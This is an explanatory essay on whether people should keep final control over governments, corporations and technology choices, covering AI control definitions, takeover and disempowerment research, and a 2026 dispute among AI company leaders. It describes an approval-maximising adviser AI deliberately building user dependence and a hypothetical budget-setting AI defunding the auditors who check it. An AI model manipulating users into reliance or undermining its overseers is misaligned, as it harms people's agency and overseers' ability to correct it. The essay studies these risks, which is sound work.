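# Should Humans Remain in Control of Governments, Corporations and Technology Choices? The Premise Behind AI Safety Policy

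## The premise and where it comes from

The human-control premise is the claim that people should keep the final say over governments, corporations and major technology choices. AI safety policy consists of the laws, company rules and international proposals that aim to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, and much of it takes this premise for granted. Someone can accept the premise and still want AI systems to do most of the world's work, or think that people have governed themselves rather badly so far.

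A hypothetical transport ministry chooses each year which roads and railways to build. At first, an AI system ranks the proposals, and officials read the ranking, argue about it and often overrule it. A few years later, the system also drafts the decisions and the reasons for them, and a senior official signs. Later still, the ministry stops requiring a signature, so the system decides, the money is spent and officials receive a notice. If the roads improve throughout, have people lost anything, and at which step?

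The ministry lost control at the drafting stage, and dropping the signature only made the loss visible. The last step is the more obvious answer, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does treat recommending and executing as different responsibilities, because permission to act directly can change how fast and how far the consequences spread and whether anyone can undo them, and it removes a chance to review the decision first. But the paper also points out that reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. An official who signs sixty drafts before lunch has almost none of these.

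There is also a case that people lose the final say later, when they can no longer take the work back. If the ministry lets the system decide but keeps engineers who could rank the projects themselves, and if parliament can still change the system's goals, then the ministry has handed over a task it can reclaim. Once those engineers have retired and nobody has replaced them, the minister still has the legal power to switch the system off but could not run the ministry without it. Sienicki and Sienicki judge control by whether people could reclaim the work in practice, not just by whether they have the right to. The three job descriptions (adviser, drafter, decider) leave out these details, so they don't settle when people lose the final say, which can happen before or after the system formally takes over.

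### What the premise covers

People have the final say over something if they can settle it last, by overruling a decision, changing the goal behind it, or ending the whole arrangement. They don't have to make every decision. The word "keep" in the premise suggests that people have the final say today. Some critics dispute that, but whether people should have it is a separate question.

Governments come first in the premise because they make law, collect taxes and use force, and nobody can simply opt out of them. Corporations need separate mention because a country could keep an entirely human parliament while its large firms, managed by AI that no owner or board could redirect, determined what most people work at and what they can buy. A company could still appoint an AI chief executive without violating the premise, provided that a human board could follow its plans and dismiss it.

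Technology choices are decisions about which technologies to build, how fast, and which to leave unbuilt. The largest one now in dispute concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People could also lose these choices through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help, even if no government or board gives up any power. Parts of that process already exist. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, said Claude was writing over 90% of its codebase in September 2026. But writing code is different from choosing what to build, and CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Anthropic does not expect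 Claude to build one frontier model after another safely without meaningful human supervision.

Control is also different from alignment, which means that an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. A system can be misaligned without any malice. If the ministry's engineers tell it to maximise minutes saved per pound, it may cut bus routes to villages because the goal doesn't mention them. If the ministry has kept the final say, officials can notice this and stop it. If the system were perfectly aligned but nobody could remove it, the villages would keep their buses, but people would still have lost the final say. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), an early and influential list of commitments for AI research from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks, include value alignment and human control as separate items.

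The term "human control" is often also used for a narrower demand, human oversight, which is the supervision of a particular AI system by people who can intervene, such as a radiologist who checks a program's reading of a scan. A society can have plenty of oversight and little final say. Every AI system in a transport ministry might have an attentive supervisor while nobody, including the minister, could still change the direction of transport policy. People can also keep the final say with little oversight. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist interviewed about the Asilomar list in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), gave the example of a walking robot. Nobody decides where each foot lands, but someone has decided to leave that to the machine, subject to higher-level commands, and that is enough. The philosopher Patrick Lin similarly told Conn that how much human control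 is needed depends on the kind of decision. Someone who accepts the premise can therefore be comfortable with little oversight in many areas, but will care a great deal about who chooses those areas.

### Four readings

People accept the premise for different reasons, and the differences start to matter when giving up control looks attractive. Suppose a company can prove that its AI system would govern a country better than any human government could, and offers to install it permanently. People would live longer, fewer would be poor, and nobody would get a contract through family connections.

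Some people value human control as an end in itself. They think running our own affairs is part of what makes human lives go well, much as raising a child is part of a parent's life even if a professional would make fewer mistakes. They would turn the offer down, and they would think an electorate was wrong to accept it even by a majority of ninety per cent, because the vote would not replace the control that voters gave up.

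Others see human control as a right of the governed. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports a November 2026 post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the case for AI rule with old arguments for autocracy, and held that faster or more efficient decisions would not justify the loss. Legitimacy here means an authority's right to rule, as distinct from how well it rules. On this view, people should refuse the company's offer, but they might accept a different one, because the right is theirs to exercise. Someone who sees control as a right could accept a fair referendum vote to install the system for five years, with a guaranteed election at the end. Someone who values control as an end in itself would still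 regret it. A permanent installation is harder to defend in terms of rights, because it also binds people who are too young to vote or not yet born.

Read correctly, the premise also rules out a general governing by decree with an obedient AI system to carry out his orders. A careless version would allow this because a human is still in control, even though the people the general governs have no say at all.

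On the safeguard reading, human control is valuable because AI systems make mistakes and people need a way to catch them. John Havens, who led an initiative on AI ethics at the engineering body IEEE, told Conn that humans need to be in the loop until systems can show that leaving humans out is beneficial more often than not. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, thought that people are content with machine decisions that match what they would have decided themselves with more intelligence, data and time, and that they want to intervene only when the decisions differ. Someone who reasons like this should accept the company's offer, because the proof has made human control unnecessary as a precaution.

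In practice, most of the difficulty would be in the proof. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn that she did not know how people could trust a system vastly smarter than themselves, since the usual methods of verification seem to fail. So a believer in the safeguard reading might refuse a real offer as firmly as anyone else, but only that refusal would rest on doubts that better evidence could remove.

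On the remaining reading, the premise is a starting point that people can share for different reasons. For example, a bishop, a trade unionist and a safety engineer might be drafting a law on AI in government. The bishop wants a preamble that grounds human authority in a dignity God gave to people alone, but the engineer can't sign that. Someone who holds the premise as a shared starting point would advise them to drop the preamble and keep the operative clause, under which ministers decide rather than AI systems, because all three can vote for it. The same adviser would answer the company's offer with "not now", because accepting would split the drafters and might be impossible to undo, while refusing leaves them free to reconsider. This reading claims less than the others. It relies on whatever reasons the parties already have, so it offers little guidance when those reasons conflict and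 a decision cannot wait.

Real statements often mix these readings. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would rather never have superintelligence than give up human control of the future to get it. This puts control above any benefit the technology could bring, so it fits the end-in-itself or right reading. On the same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that limits on how smart superintelligence gets relative to people could rise as confidence in safety measures grows and human capabilities expand, which is closer to the safeguard reading. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports both statements. The two positions are compatible while confidence in safety measures is low. If that confidence became very high, Altman would have to say whether control was the goal or only a precaution.

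### What makes it foundational

A premise is foundational when people derive other positions from it without arguing for it each time. A finance minister who proposes a tax, for example, does not begin by defending elections. The human-control premise is foundational in this sense, but not necessarily certain. People argue about it outside the debates on individual bills, and if it fails there, a whole group of policies loses the same support at once, though some will have other support. One way to find out which policies depend on the premise is to drop it and look for clauses that no longer have a purpose.

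One example is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in September 2025, which more than 100,000 people have signed. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". "Controllably" adds something to "safely" only if people should remain in charge even of a safe system, or if being in charge is how they make sure it is safe. Either way, the signatories assume some version of the premise. By requiring public buy-in, they apply it to technology choices in particular.

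The other example comes from OpenAI, which wants to keep building AI. Its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls the premise a "core belief" and bases two proposed industry standards on it. The first would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving past successive thresholds of capability. The second would set evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, perhaps using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. People who reject the premise could still support the safeguards as a way to prevent accidents, but they would have much less reason to support the limits. OpenAI's reason for the limits is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, and someone who cared only about good outcomes would have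 little objection if it did.

The Future of Life Institute's signatories want development to stop until certain conditions hold, while Altman and Brockman call the same core belief a reason to keep building AI. The premise alone therefore doesn't settle policy. Policy also depends on other beliefs, above all about how hard it is to control a system smarter than its supervisors, and the two camps differ on those.

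### From Asilomar to a slogan

The idea that people should control their machines is old, but the wording that campaigners use in 2026 goes back to a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute coordinated a list of 23 principles there, which about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed. Principle 16, "Human Control", reads, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems ..."

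This principle is close to the human-control premise but not the same. Read literally, it would let people make a one-time choice to delegate everything permanently, as long as they had chosen the objectives first. The premise rules that out because those people would no longer have the final say. Greene raised another difficulty, telling Conn that it wasn't clear what it would mean to violate the principle, since humans create AI and some human has, in some sense, delegated any decision an AI system makes. He took the principle to mean that people should have consciously decided which decisions machines make. Even that becomes hard with flexible, open-ended systems. An employer who tells an assistant to solve a problem doesn't add "but don't murder anybody", and Greene wondered how anyone could delegate one thing to such a system without delegating everything.

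Gizmodo raised the concern about the principle that people become more inclined to hand over a task as AI gets better at it. The drafters had accepted that their list left some room for interpretation. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, told Gizmodo he hoped people would interpret another item, on "beneficial intelligence", in many ways.

In 2026 the idea returned as a slogan. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a campaigners' statement, repeated the Asilomar sentence almost word for word under the heading "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable". Religion Watch's *On/File* records that in July Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the Vicar General of Rome, insisted that matters of life and death stay under "meaningful human control", in connection with the Rome Declaration, a Vatican-backed appeal. On 4 November The Tribune reported a post in which Altman wrote that "people should always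 be in control of the future" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress. By the end of that month the heads of several AI companies were accusing one another, more or less openly, of being insincere about human control.

The common wording covers claims of different scope. Reina's claim is about decisions on survival. Altman's is about "the future", which is broad enough to include every government and corporation but too vague to guide policy for a particular body, such as a transport ministry. Companies also have commercial reasons to use such language. Amodei described some of his rivals' messaging as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to CIOL, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, at a "real competitive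 cost". However, The Tribune, citing The Washington Post, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both continued releasing advanced models after the public calls to slow down.

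## What it means for people to control an institution

People control an institution when they can understand, direct, correct and reverse what it does. Suppose a transport ministry's AI system misreads a traffic count, and the ministry approves a bypass that nobody needs. Someone has to discover the error before the contractors pour the concrete. They then need a way to cancel the road that actually stops the payments. The ministry also has to be able to cope with the cancellation, which may mean paying a penalty and, if the system has a serious fault, planning roads without it for some months.

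To control an institution, people need enough information to see a problem, enough time to respond, a workable way to stop or change course, and the ability to live with the consequences of stopping. Doing very well on three of these doesn't make up for missing the fourth. For example, if a ministry's excellent auditors report eighteen months after a road opens, the ministry learns something, but too late to have controlled that road project.

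How much people need of each depends on the decision. A quarterly review may be fine for a road-building programme. But a system that resets a set of traffic lights every minute makes about 130,000 decisions a quarter, so the same review could come too late.

Control is easy to confuse with influence, formal authority, human oversight and getting the results one wants. A haulage company that lobbies the ministry has influence because it makes some roads more likely to be built, but it can't make the decision. The minister has formal authority to cancel the bypass even if she never hears about the traffic count. Human oversight might catch the error, but it covers only the forecasting program. And the public can get exactly the roads it wants from a ministry it has no power to correct.

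### Controlling the machine or controlling what matters

Much of the writing on AI safety is about controlling the machine. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty published definitions of the AI control problem and related terms. Most of them concern how to make the system do what people intend, or at least nothing terrible. By that standard, people control a ministry's use of AI if the AI does what they intended.

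*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals that one could plausibly reach, and then reaching them reliably. Goals that would come about anyway don't count, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise, even if it wants the sun to rise.

"Should Humans Remain in Control of Governments, Corporations and Technology Choices?" lists four requirements for people to control an institution. People must be able to set goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs their plans, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. A heating system that can't cope with a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Finally, whoever or whatever does the work must have goals that fit well enough with those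 of the people in charge.

People can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI. Chin and colleagues draw an analogy with a delivery company, which doesn't steer its trucks but gets parcels delivered through routes, bonuses and rules. A ministry might likewise get good roads from a system whose reasoning nobody can follow, as long as the ministry can set the terms and inspect the results. Conversely, if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, judges can lose control of their work even though no machine has gained any.

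Some social theorists would reject the idea of controlling an institution, because they see political systems as turbulent ecologies that outsiders can disturb but never command. Chin and colleagues answer that the theorists' alternative, watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it, is very close to indirect control. That seems right for a ministry. Nobody has ever commanded every official in one, but voters clearly have more control over a ministry that changes course after an election than over one that doesn't.

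The definition is looser than institutional control in one respect. Ministers who cannot remove a perfectly aligned AI system can still set goals and achieve them. Chin and colleagues allow that someone can control one goal but not another, so these ministers control the roads but not how their country decides about roads. The human-control premise is about how the country decides, so the ability to live with stopping the system must be a separate condition.

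*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three losses that people can suffer when control fails. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach also has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they consent to it and benefit from it. Incapacitation means that AI undermines people's ability to build a flourishing life, including getting food and shelter and forming friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

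Losing institutional control is closest to disenfranchisement, but it can happen on a much smaller scale. If a human dictator decided everything, almost everybody would have lost control of their institutions, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense. People can also lose control without being incapacitated, while they are still well fed and sociable. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly allow that humanity could be permanently disempowered amid material prosperity. Bales's paper concerns AI systems that actively seize power. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and he finds the case for such AI speculative. A ministry can lose control to a far weaker system, because its own staff may stop doing the work.

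An older philosophical account also covers who is responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Tracking fails if officials care about villagers who depend on the bus but their concern doesn't affect how the system ranks projects. Tracing requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for what it does.

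Tracing rules out the excuse that the computer did it. But one well-informed engineer at a software supplier could satisfy tracing for an entire ministry, and a system that nobody can switch off could still satisfy tracking. The two conditions are a good test of whether a decision still reflects human reasons and has a responsible human author. They are much less useful for judging whether the public could get out of the arrangement.

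### How a system that can only talk gains power

An official may lose control to a system that only gives advice, even with the option of ignoring it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a mathematical model in which the freedom to ignore advice shrinks with use. He gives the everyday example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver has the same goals but could no longer work out the route alone.

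The model runs in rounds. In each round the person does what the advice directs with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This $\varepsilon$ is the person's reliance, and it changes from round to round:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is how much the latest message builds reliance (high for flattering, engaging messages), and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. With $\eta = 0.1$ and no fading, two messages raise a wholly independent person's reliance to 0.10 and then to 0.19. The second increase is smaller because the person has less independence left to lose.

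Oberman assumes that the adviser's reward is the user's approval. A message that builds dependence is slightly less useful than a plain answer and loses a little approval, $c$, in that round. But a user who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answers $\alpha\varepsilon$ higher. Whether building reliance increases the adviser's total approval therefore depends on how long the relationship lasts.

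In Oberman's numerical example, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, and approval counts 95% as much with each round of delay. A dependence-building message at the start of a session lowers the reward by 0.1, then adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. After discounting, those additions total about 0.097 in a fifteen-round session and 0.102 in a sixteen-round session, so the message raises the total reward only if the session lasts at least sixteen rounds. If the session never ends, Oberman's formulas imply that the highest reward comes from building reliance for 64 rounds and only answering after that. By then, the person follows the advice about 47% of the time. The less the reward discounts later approval, the closer that figure gets to 100%.

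Oberman measures the person's loss by the best result they can still guarantee whatever the adviser says. In his simplest case, the person chooses each round between a hard task that they value and an easy alternative, and at reliance $\varepsilon$ they can guarantee only $1-\varepsilon$ of the full value. If the adviser is benevolent and only ever recommends what the person would have chosen, the results don't change, but the guarantee at any given level of reliance is just as low because the person couldn't resist if the advice turned bad.

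This also explains why a safety check at launch doesn't help much: it certifies the user's reliance on the first day, but the conversation then changes that reliance. Oberman finds that a fixed outside limit on reliance bounds how much of the guarantee is lost, and that wiping the system's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. However, the limit also restricts good advice, and the wipes remove useful continuity. Neither measure undoes the damage bad advice has already done, so a ministry that limits its reliance after building the bypass still has the bypass.

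The result depends on several assumptions, some easier to accept than others:

- The adviser's own messages change the user's reliance. This does most of the work, because if reliance stayed fixed, the check at launch would be sound.
- Approval rises with reliance. If it didn't, the adviser would gain nothing by building reliance. Oberman takes this as given and does not measure it.
- Building reliance costs some approval now. If it cost nothing, it would pay in sessions of almost any length, and the jump between fifteen rounds and sixteen would disappear.
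- The adviser can recommend anything the person might do. An adviser that could only say "do B", but won approval when the person did A, would be worse off with a more obedient user. The assumption is realistic for a language model, which can produce almost any text.
- When people don't follow the advice, they act as if they hadn't heard it. This is the hardest to accept. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route.

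Someone who uses advice critically in this way can guarantee an outcome at least as good as the person in the model can, so the model may overstate the critical user's loss. But if both rely fully on the advice, they are equally exposed to loss.

The model has another gap when applied to a ministry, because reliance in it falls only by fading, never because someone has found a mistake and decided to check more carefully. Officials can order an audit, which could act as the outside limit. But they use the system too, and Oberman leaves open whether such limits would hold across a whole society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes human influence declining at that scale without any sudden takeover. Oberman's parameters are illustrative, so fifteen rounds is not a safe session length. The difference between what people get and what they could still secure if the advice turned bad does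 carry over to institutions.

### Two ministries with the same acceptance rate

A roads ministry and a ports ministry each receive 1,000 AI recommendations a year and accept 990. At each ministry, 50 of the recommendations are faulty, though nobody knows this at first.

The roads ministry picks 200 recommendations at random and has its engineers check them before it commits any money. They find ten faulty ones, and the ministry overrules those and accepts the other 190, along with the 800 that nobody checked. The ports ministry checks none of its recommendations. It overrules ten because the minister's office finds them politically awkward, which is unrelated to whether they are sound. On average, 0.5 of those ten will be faulty.

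The acceptance rate is the share accepted unchecked, plus the share checked multiplied by how often the checkers agree. For the roads ministry, this is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.99. For the ports ministry, which reviews only the ten it wants to reject, it is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. A third ministry that checked everything and agreed with 99% of it would also have a rate of 0.99. The rate therefore doesn't show how much a ministry accepts on trust and how much it accepts because its checkers agree.

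An outsider would need at least two measurements to tell the roads ministry from the ports ministry. The first is the rate at which each ministry catches faults. An inspector could plant faulty recommendations and count how many each ministry stops before spending any money. The roads ministry should stop about a fifth, if its engineers recognise every fault they look at, and the ports ministry about one in a hundred. The second is a withdrawal test, in which the inspector would switch the system off for two weeks and measure how much of the normal work gets done. Suppose the roads ministry manages 70% and the ports ministry 5%.

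| | Roads ministry | Ports ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 990 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| Independently checked | 200 | 0 |
| Faulty ones stopped, on average | 10 | 0.5 |
| Ministry's own estimate of the fault rate | 5% | None |
| Work done with the system off | 70% | 5% |

The roads ministry catches only a fifth of its faulty projects and still builds about 40 of them a year. But it has reason to expect roughly that number, and it can look for a pattern in the ten it found, enlarge the sample, or go back to planning by hand. The ports ministry has the same fault rate but doesn't know it, and could do little about it even if it found out.

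Sampling also has limits. If a data error spoiled one recommendation in ten, 200 checks would almost certainly reveal it. If a fault affected one in a hundred, the checks would miss it about one year in ten. If only one project were disastrous, there would be an 80% chance that no engineer checked it. So the ministry would have to check every one of the largest projects.

It is hard to judge people's capacities from records of what they accepted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, has a similar limit. Privacy restrictions confined it to single transcripts, and it measures disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities. It counts the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see their situation accurately, form their own values, or act on those values. The same rule suits a ministry, which needs someone who can tell whether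 a traffic forecast is absurd, even if nobody there can still add up construction costs by hand.

### A signature and an off switch

A minister might sign all of the thousand recommendations her staff send her each year without reading them. She has time to read them, since they amount to about four per working day, and she could stop any project by refusing to sign. But considered apart from her staff, she lacks the information to control anything. She would still satisfy a law that reserved ministerial office for humans.

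People can control a ministry even if its minister does not, because others can supply what she lacks. If she runs the roads ministry, engineers have checked a fifth of the projects before the papers reach her, and they could take over if the system failed. People have a fair degree of control over that ministry, even though her signature adds little. If she runs the ports ministry, she was the last person who might have noticed a problem.

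Ministers were signing papers they hadn't read long before AI. Under this definition, people still control a department that works this way, provided that someone in it can explain a decision and has a workable way to correct it. Without such a person, even a department staffed entirely by humans would be out of control.

It is harder to say whether an off switch gives people control. Suppose an AI system allocates beds, staff and drugs across a country's hospitals, and the health minister has a switch that stops it at once. She gets good reports and has time to act on them, but stopping the system would halt the hospitals and kill, say, 200 people in the week before staff could reorganise. She would use the switch if a fault was going to kill thousands, but she would be wrong to use it if the fault was going to kill 50, even if everyone could see the fault. She therefore has control only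 over failures that would do more harm than stopping the system.

People can't live without electricity either, but they don't usually conclude that they have lost control of the power grid, because they rarely need to shut it down to correct it. They can replace the operator, change the prices or repair one substation without cutting off everyone else. So the fourth condition should apply to the least harmful correction that would work, which is often much less drastic than stopping everything. If the health minister could return one hospital at a time to last month's version of the system, or to paper records that its staff had practised using, a correction might cause two or three deaths instead of 200. She could then act on the fault that was going to kill 50.

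## Delegating tasks and handing over authority

A health minister who lets an AI system allocate hospital beds has delegated the task if she can return her hospitals to paper records one at a time. If she can't, or if nobody ever meant her to be able to, she has handed over authority for it. The task is the same in both cases, so a list of tasks can't show where delegation ends. People mostly argue about such lists anyway, as the heads of the largest AI companies did publicly in November 2026.

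### The dispute of November 2026

On 22 October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard about a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. On 18 November, OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

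In his early November post about people always being in control of the future, Altman had already also opposed the idea that humans could end up doing whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward, as Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026) reports. He was probably answering Amodei, though the article mentions no target. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans".

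In a New York Times interview on 18 November, Altman called handing control to AI a "terrible idea" and said it could happen by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he thought people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplated or advocated such a transfer, and that he and Brockman disagreed about the risks and the remedies. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he also said preventing the transfer would require companies to account for competitive pressure. Earlier that month, he had said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", that was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote against a "handover" of society to AI.

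Three days later, Mills (2026) named Anthropic in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. She cited unnamed sources for the claim that people there commonly believed humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions told her of a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. As she describes the reasoning, people would have no good grounds for keeping control, and might even be wrong to keep it, once AI had clearly become better than they are at curing diseases or preventing disasters. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

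Mills's report is hard to assess because she doesn't say how many employees hold the view, and "a consensus among some employees" could mean a dozen people or a thousand. The only internal document she cites is a product vision slide, several years old, that came out in litigation and described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Two other sources offer some support. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone who builds AI at a large, unnamed lab. He told her that permanent human disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Ball told Axios that the view was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles and that some who held it thought it was good. This makes it fairly credible that many people in the industry expect a handover, but it is much weaker evidence that people at Anthropic in particular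 want one.

Amodei answered on X the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints in full. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and said that if he believed in it, he would have argued for it openly, as he had for other unpopular views. He pointed out that he had written against AI labs usurping power, which by implication included usurping it to give to an AI.

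He distinguished AI "running the world" from AI doing specific tasks more completely, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software end to end. He called his view on such tasks "mixed". He thought society might want to limit AI that builds the next generation of AI, and that it might make sense to slow or stop some deployments to give workers time to adapt. He also urged caution about trusting AI with alignment research, and expected people would sometimes prefer to do things themselves even when AI could do them better.

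This denial contradicts the report less than it seems to. Amodei denied that he wants people to surrender their free will. Mills's sources described a view among employees about surrendering "some" decision-making power, although she also attributed the underlying reasoning to Amodei. The phrase "free will" came from her headline and from critics who feared that surrendering some decisions would lead to surrendering free will. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting.

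An AFP story in The Straits Times contrasted the denial with two of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February he told The New York Times that people would want to "turn it over" to AI where lives or safety were at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be the leaders and would be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". AFP wrote that he had not addressed his previous remarks. He had not addressed these two, but he did address a third, which Axios had also cited, that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy. He replied that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let anyone use its existing models for such weapons.

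The February remark fits his distinction if he had things like self-driving cars in mind. The 2024 remark is harder to classify. Amodei was talking about research laboratories where AI acts as the professor and people act as the students. An AI that gives people orders is doing more than a bounded task, though it isn't governing a society. The passage on distributing resources fits worst, since deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. But Amodei had offered it as one possibility and noted that the distribution could derive from human values. His reply cites the same essay as evidence that people should make the political decisions, because it also has an extended section on AI as an aid to citizens.

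Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without making their products any different. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him on this. The charge seems largely right about products, since all these companies sell systems that automate longer and longer tasks. But Amodei says Anthropic's products do the same, so his distinction doesn't obviously guide what a company builds any better than the slogans do. Five days later OpenAI proposed limits on the capability of superintelligence, which would be more than a slogan if companies kept to them. Everyone involved also had a commercial interest. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic had listed its shares a week before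 the dispute, and that they dipped below their first-day price on the day it happened.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) makes a different objection, that Amodei can't claim to favour democratic control while building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that. The objection is about who chooses technologies, so Amodei could be sincere about keeping AI out of government and still have no answer to it.

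### From driving a car to writing a budget

The distinction between governing a society and doing bounded work is clear at the extremes. Comparing Amodei's three examples with three tasks that belong to the state helps show how clear it is in between. The six tasks differ in whether people can reverse a decision, how many people it affects, how far it depends on value judgements, and whether the state can force people to accept it.

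Some of a self-driving car's decisions can cause irreversible harm, such as killing a pedestrian. But each decision affects only the people nearby, and few decisions involve value judgements, because the passenger has chosen the destination and a legislature has set the speed limit. Many people accept this delegation if the accident figures are good. So the possibility of irreversible harm doesn't by itself turn delegation into a handover of authority, provided that regulators can still take the cars off the road.

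Designing a drug can affect more people than driving a car, because one molecule may reach millions of patients. But the drug goes through years of trials before it is sold, a regulator decides whether to approve it, and a patient can usually refuse it. Drug design is arguably easier to delegate than driving, because nothing the AI decides takes effect until several people have agreed to it.

**Writing software.** Delegating this work can make mistakes harder to reverse, though the reason is less obvious. Programmers can restore yesterday's version of a payroll program in minutes, but only while somebody understands the code well enough to notice a fault. The software may also be the next AI system. In November METR, an independent research organisation, reported that human researchers remained in control of AI development at Anthropic and mostly used AI as an assistant. The Indian Express'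 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. An AI might write either a payroll program or a successor model end to end, but the successor could change how well people can supervise everything else. Amodei makes an exception for the successor, so one of the tasks he classes as bounded isn't bounded.

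**Setting interest rates.** The scope is now national, and the task involves a value judgement. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule of thumb for central banks:

$$i = 2 + \pi + 0.5(\pi - 2) + 0.5\,y$$

Here $i$ is the interest rate, $\pi$ is inflation, and $y$ is how far the economy's output is above its sustainable level, all in per cent. If inflation is 4% and output is 2% too low, the rule gives 2 + 4 + 1 − 1 = 6%. If the bank doubles the weight on output from 0.5 to 1, it gives 5%. Whether borrowers should pay 6% or 5% depends partly on how the economy works, which an AI might know better than anyone. But it also depends on how much one minds unemployment compared with inflation, which better forecasts don't settle.

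Many democracies already leave interest rates to unelected officials. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England sets the rate. An AI system that replaced the committee would be both governing and doing bounded work, so Amodei's distinction between the two doesn't settle how to treat it. Using the system would still be delegation if ministers could change the target and bring the committee back, and if there were still economists able to sit on it.

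**Sentencing an offender** is much harder to delegate than setting an interest rate, even though it affects one person and those close to them rather than a whole country. The state is using force against someone who can't opt out, and an appeal court that frees a prisoner early can't give back the years already served. The judge also has to decide what this person deserves, and the offender can reasonably expect to hear the reasons from someone accountable for them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score as long as the score did not determine the sentence. That condition protects the offender only if judges are willing to disagree with the score.

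**Allocating a national budget.** A budget affects the whole country, requires value judgements in almost every line, and coerces people through taxes. Parliament can pass a different budget next year, but it can't easily reopen a medical school that has closed in the meantime. Unlike a self-driving car, which can't cut the funding of the traffic police, an AI system that sets the budget would control the funding of the auditors, courts and statisticians who might discover its mistakes. It could cut the audit office simply because auditors produce little that counts towards its measure of success.

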